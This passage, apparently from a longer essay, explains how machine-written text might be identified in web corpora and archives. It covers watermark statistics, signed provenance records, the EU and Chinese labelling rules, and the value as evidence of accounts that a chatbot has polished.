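Developers already run quality filters, but these mainly detect badly formed pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. Two Common Crawl snapshots contained 36 pages from the maze. Processing removed 35, but one reached FineWeb. Its sentences made no sense, yet the language filter classified it as English with a confidence score of 98.5 per cent. Fluent chatbot prose would probably pass much more often.

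### How a watermark works

A company that runs a model can make its text easier to recognise by adding a statistical watermark. One common design has three steps:

1. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding token determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into two halves, called green and red.
2. The software slightly raises the probability of the green tokens, and the model then picks one as usual.
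3. Someone with the key later repeats the splits and counts the green tokens in a text.

About half of the tokens in human writing should be green by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, which human text would reach by chance less than once in 100 million times. A 25-token sentence with the same green share has a z of only 2, which about one human sentence in 40 would reach. Paraphrasing also weakens the mark. If it reduced the green share of the 200-token text to 60 per cent, z would fall to 2.8. A cut-off low enough to catch that text would wrongly flag about 1,800 of the 760,000 human pages in the cleaning example.

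The watermark is also weakest in names, dates and quotations, where the model has little choice of words. Even a strong watermark doesn't mean the content is invented. If a model transcribed the 1874 strike report and rephrased it slightly, the result might carry a watermark even though the information came from a journalist.

A missing watermark proves much less than a clear one. The text may come from a model that adds no watermark or one that uses a key the tester doesn't have. Translation may have removed the watermark, or someone may have run a downloaded model with watermarking switched off. Suppose half of the machine-written pages in the cleaning example had a detectable watermark and no human page did. After the developer removed the marked pages, 120,000 machine-written and 760,000 human pages would remain, so an unmarked page would still have about a 14 per cent chance of being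 machine-written.

### Signed records of origin

A publisher can instead attach evidence to text it wants others to trust. It computes the text's fingerprint, as archives do to prove a date, and adds details such as the writer's name. It then signs both with a private key, a number that only the publisher holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed a word of the text or the writer's name.

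A valid digital signature is strong evidence that the key's owner issued that exact text, unless someone stole the key. It is much weaker evidence of how the text was written, because a newspaper can sign a chatbot's article as easily as a reporter's. The signed record may include a statement that nobody used AI, but the signature is evidence only of who made that statement. The statement still has some value, because readers can hold a named publisher responsible if it is false.

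Photographs are easier to certify because a camera can sign an image as it takes it. Writing has no equivalent moment, and even software that recorded every keystroke couldn't rule out that a person was copying a chatbot's answer. Schnell distinguishes between judging whether a text reads like machine output, working out what process produced it, and vouching for who wrote it and in what circumstances. A signature alone does none of these, but it can support the third if a trusted witness supervised the writing.

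Signed records would also favour established publishers. The warehouse worker probably has no signing key, and may have good reason not to put a name to an account that an employer could read. A corpus limited to signed text would lean towards institutions, much as the surviving Victorian press leans towards the propertied classes. A signed record is a better reason to keep a text than a missing one is to discard it. To use the records even in this way, developers would have to stop discarding them when they extract plain text from a page.

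### What the law requires for text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Most of the article's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain their scope. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

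The mark can be invisible to readers. A visible disclosure is required only for machine-written text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A website would therefore have to add a notice to a chatbot's article about the warehouse strike if it published the article unchecked, but a newspaper would not if its editor had reviewed the article and the newspaper took responsibility for it.

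The marking duty doesn't apply to systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, as Paul Weiss notes. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. The duty covers open-source systems but not a model released on its own. The Commission encourages developers of such models to build in a mark, but because they don't have to, a person who downloads one may be able to produce unmarked text.

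In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The code generally calls for several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Breaking the underlying law can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

China's rules are older and require more visible labels. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. Chatbots and writing tools must display a notice at the beginning, end or another suitable point in the text, or in the interface around it. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

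Chinese platforms that distribute content must look for these labels and add their own notice. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of machine generation, it marks the content as suspected. Users can ask a provider for text without the visible notice, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

Hidden labels in metadata disappear when someone copies plain text from a file into a web page. Much of the text written since 2022 also predates both sets of rules, and the EU does not require labels on content generated before 2 August 2026, according to Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*. The rules may help future historians identify some machine-written text from 2026 onwards, but historians will need other evidence for the first years after ChatGPT's release.

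### Testimony that a model has polished

Suppose the warehouse worker's first language is Spanish, and the worker wrote a rough account in English and had a chatbot improve it. In a sense, the worker and the chatbot both wrote the post, but only the worker was at the strike.

Detectors often flag human writing that a model has edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but after a model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 per cent and GPTZero flagged 38 per cent. For edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80 and 49 per cent. Help from ChatGPT made non-native writing less likely to be flagged in Liang and colleagues' experiment, but with a current detector the same help could make it more likely.

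Pangram isn't necessarily wrong to flag these abstracts, since a model did change them. The mistake would be to treat the flag as a judgement on the evidence. Who chose the words and how the writer knows what happened are separate questions:

| Text about the strike | Who chose the words | Value as evidence of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own draft | A person | First-hand testimony |
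| The draft after a chatbot polished it | A person and a model | First-hand testimony, with less reliable wording |
| A blogger's post repeating a rumour | A person | Weak, unless someone can trace the rumour |
| A chatbot's article with no sources | A model | Almost none, though it shows what chatbots produced at the time |

Historians have long worked with testimony that someone else wrote down, such as clerks' records of what witnesses said in court and letters dictated by people who could not write. They ask what the intermediary might have changed, and the same question applies to a chatbot. It might turn "I think there were about forty of us" into "forty workers took part", which removes the doubt, or "Ana told me the gate was locked" into "the gate was locked", which makes hearsay read like something the worker saw. Sanjurjo's team found that models kept turning prison registers into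 stories of redemption, so the model may also have shaped the story in a polished account.

The original draft would settle most of these doubts. An archivist collecting accounts of the strike could ask the worker for it, keep it with the final version, and record which model made the changes. The archivist could also read the polished text back to the worker in Spanish and note any corrections.

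A developer with a million crawled pages can't do this for each one. In the cleaning example, some of the 216,000 pages counted as correct removals may be first-hand accounts, because Visokay and colleagues' 24 per cent includes human text that a model revised. If the developer keeps the removed pages, someone could at least look for those accounts later.
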